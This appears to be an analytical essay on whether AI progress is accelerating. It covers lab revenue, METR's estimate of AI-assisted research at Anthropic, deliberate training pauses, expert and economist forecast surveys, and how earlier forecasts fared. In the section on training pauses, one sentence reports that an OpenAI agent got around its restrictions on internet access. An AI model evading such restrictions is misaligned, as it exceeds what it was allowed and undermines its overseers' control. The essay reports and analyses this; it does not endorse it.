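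The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which pays for the chips, has accelerated even though OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown at a roughly steady rate. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the total, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company has revenue of 20 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 2 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The acceleration ends when the faster-growing company makes up nearly all of the total. Hanson explained the jumps between economic eras in the same way, as a small,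 fast-growing sector outgrowing a large, slow one.

METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with its own development accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up at Anthropic, with other causes more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold and the same share applies, the figure is about 1.3. AI helps mostly as an assistant. Employees told METR that it does not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though they see early signs of such contributions.

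This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop in the models of self-improvement is operating. It doesn't show that the loop could keep going by itself, because the laboratories are rapidly adding people and chips, and nobody has observed what happens when they stop. METR saw no serious shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the result.

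### Training pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to slow their own progress on purpose, which makes the curves harder to interpret. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. In September, after an agent got around its restrictions on internet access, the company announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks that summer.

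If the Epoch index rises 14 points a year, a two-week pause would hold it back by about half a point, which is far too little to notice. A three-month pause would hold it back by 3.5 points, or about 7 at Anthropic's recent pace. An analyst who didn't know about the pause could mistake the flat stretch for the top of a logistic curve.

When a company holds back a finished model, the public record flattens in the same way, even though the delay doesn't slow research. Once the company releases the model, perhaps together with its successor, the record jumps and progress seems to accelerate. Dating each model by the end of its training would remove this distortion, but for most models only the companies know that date.

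## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

The past year's measurements fit a single jump, a higher steady rate and a rising rate about equally well. In surveys, researchers rarely ask experts which of these they expect. They usually ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and the answers don't show how fast things will change afterwards.

### A tenfold speed-up after human-level AI

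AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. Some respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In both years, the median respondent thought there was an "even chance" (41 to 60 per cent) that the argument was broadly correct.

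Other respondents assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimated the chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. A third question asked about the chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions within the same periods, and the medians were 10 and 60 per cent. AI Impacts gave each participant only one of the three questions, so no one had to give consistent answers across them.

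The typical respondent thus expected a much faster pace eventually, but probably not a sudden leap. A tenfold speed-up fits both the continuation and break views, as Ord's example showed, so this expectation doesn't settle the dispute between them. None of the three questions was about whether the pace would keep rising afterwards.

The median answers about the argument and about faster progress were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed enormously over that time. Researchers revised their dates for human-level AI but not their views of what would follow it, perhaps because they had seen no evidence on that question.

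In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17 per cent said it had been faster in the first half. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress had accelerated. They may be right, but steady exponential growth could give the same impression, as it did with Adams's coal figures.

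### Dates that move with the question

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of the respondents. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

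| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts in the two columns should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks, but in the latest edition they are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap in the earlier editions.

Another difference in wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought human-level AI would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The shift is probably real, because AI Impacts had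 used the same two wordings the year before.

The combined date also depends on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose half a panel is certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 and the other half is certain that it will not arrive before 2090. The average probability then stays at 50 per cent from 2035 to 2090. Adding one respondent to either half would move the combined date to 2035 or 2090, although opinion had hardly changed.

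### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In its April and May 2026 survey, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

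According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier, so the three-year gap between the groups is small compared with the uncertainty within either.

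People often quote these years without the condition that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is only 80 per cent, the overall chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. By a rough calculation, that happens around 2057.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24 per cent to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11 per cent to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. They therefore thought AI about as likely to exceed electricity's impact as to match it. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures. Their average rating had risen by 0.39 of a level in nine months, about twice the experts' increase. The scale ranks the size of an impact, not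 how growth changes over time, so a rating of 9 is not a forecast of runaway growth.

In a 2025 survey, the average expert on the panel thought that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23 per cent probability, but the institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a note appended to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The predicted share of panellists is different from a probability because, if every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all be certain that most of the panel would not.

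### Economists and growth under advanced AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what AI would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median forecast in every group was for growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

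Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems by 2030 surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers finish years-long projects in months or days. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance and expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050 if it came true, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. American growth averaged about 4 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s, so if 3.5 per cent is the median, at least half of the economists expected growth within the historical range even after AI had taken over much of research.

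An economy that grows 2.5 per cent a year becomes 1.9 times as large over 25 years, and one that grows 3.5 per cent a year becomes 2.4 times as large. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity in an economy with AGI could grow by more than 18 per cent a year. At that rate, productivity would be more than 60 times as high after 25 years. They also cite Daron Acemoglu, who calculates that AI adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term.

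In the terms used at the start, these economists accept that the inventor may change but doubt that the growth law will. Most of the experts' disagreement came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

The economists supported their main forecasts by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. These are serious reasons, and the record of electricity supports several of them. But a forecast based on past growth is not independent evidence that future growth will resemble the past. Some respondents argued that the rapid scenario would reduce output because many people would stop working. Unrest or bad policy could reduce output, but the scenario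 itself doesn't imply a fall, because machines could do most of the work those people had done.

The medians also do not reflect small chances of extreme outcomes. An economist who sees a 10 per cent chance of 20 per cent annual growth and otherwise expects 3 per cent will report a median of about 3 per cent. But Karger and colleagues found that respondents considered a much wider range of growth rates plausible in the rapid scenario.

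### Who answers the surveys

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. A bias in the other direction is also likely, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its list of researchers to survey. Their staff, who have used models that other researchers have not, are therefore probably underrepresented.

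*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. They disagreed about the timing and likelihood of recursive improvement, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The study defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But if each round takes less time and adds as much as the last, growth is faster than exponential. Someone who expects today's exponential trends to continue could therefore accept the exponential growth in this definition but reject the idea that each round is faster.

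Forecasts from inside the companies are much bolder than those in the surveys. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Company leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also need to sell products and persuade investors.

Only a few small surveys have covered acceleration itself. METR (2025) ran a pilot with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the participants gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Those numbers look low beside METR's later estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, though that estimate uses a different measure and covers only one company.

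AI researchers disagree even about what AI can already do. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 of them about systems that help to create better versions of themselves with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent said that this ability already existed, while 35 per cent thought it was between 3 and 25 years away. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the survey was online, but a split this wide over current technology suggests that respondents understood the description differently.

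Asking more people does not remove errors they share. Most forecasters look at the same few charts, so a fault in METR's time horizon, for instance, could mislead all of them. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when estimating when human-level AI would arrive, so their estimates don't account for a war or, arguably, a long, deliberate pause.

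### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the years 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to check. He later graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the 2009 predictions independently. In his 2013 results, they judged a little over 40 per cent true or weakly true and about the same share false or weakly false. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false.

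Kurzweil was right that most people would carry wireless computers and that some would talk to software as a companion. But he wrongly expected people to dictate most text in 2009 and reliable household robots to be everywhere by 2019. Computing became cheaper at roughly the rate his forecasts required, so his mistakes count mainly against his assumption that cheap computing would quickly lead to working products and new habits.

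AI researchers have revised their forecasts about jobs in a similar way. Grace and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2023, the expected dates for automating the work of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons moved later, while the date for automating AI research moved earlier. The new dates are still only forecasts, but they suggest that people had underestimated how hard physical and face-to-face work is to automate.

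### Forecasts of AI progress

On tests of ability, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted AI results. In 2025 it found that, on four AI measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent and specialists about 25 per cent. One measure was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and specialists in 2030, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

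When forecasters with good records miss badly, it is one sign that events are moving faster than people can anticipate. But four related measures are too few to establish this. Such a miss also doesn't show that progress accelerated, because forecasters who assumed a steady rate that was too low would have made the same mistake.

The institute's 2026 panel may have repeated it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This was in effect a forecast of a sharp slowdown. If the horizon had kept doubling from 1.5 hours every 129 days, the rate Globaia gives for the 50 per cent horizon since 2023, it would have reached about 6 hours by December. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

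The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in *AI 2027*. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman AI programmers that the scenario placed in March 2027 would arrive about a year later. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The grade and the update came out within a year of each other, so even forecasters who follow AI full-time and publish their scores can change their expectations greatly on a few months of new data.
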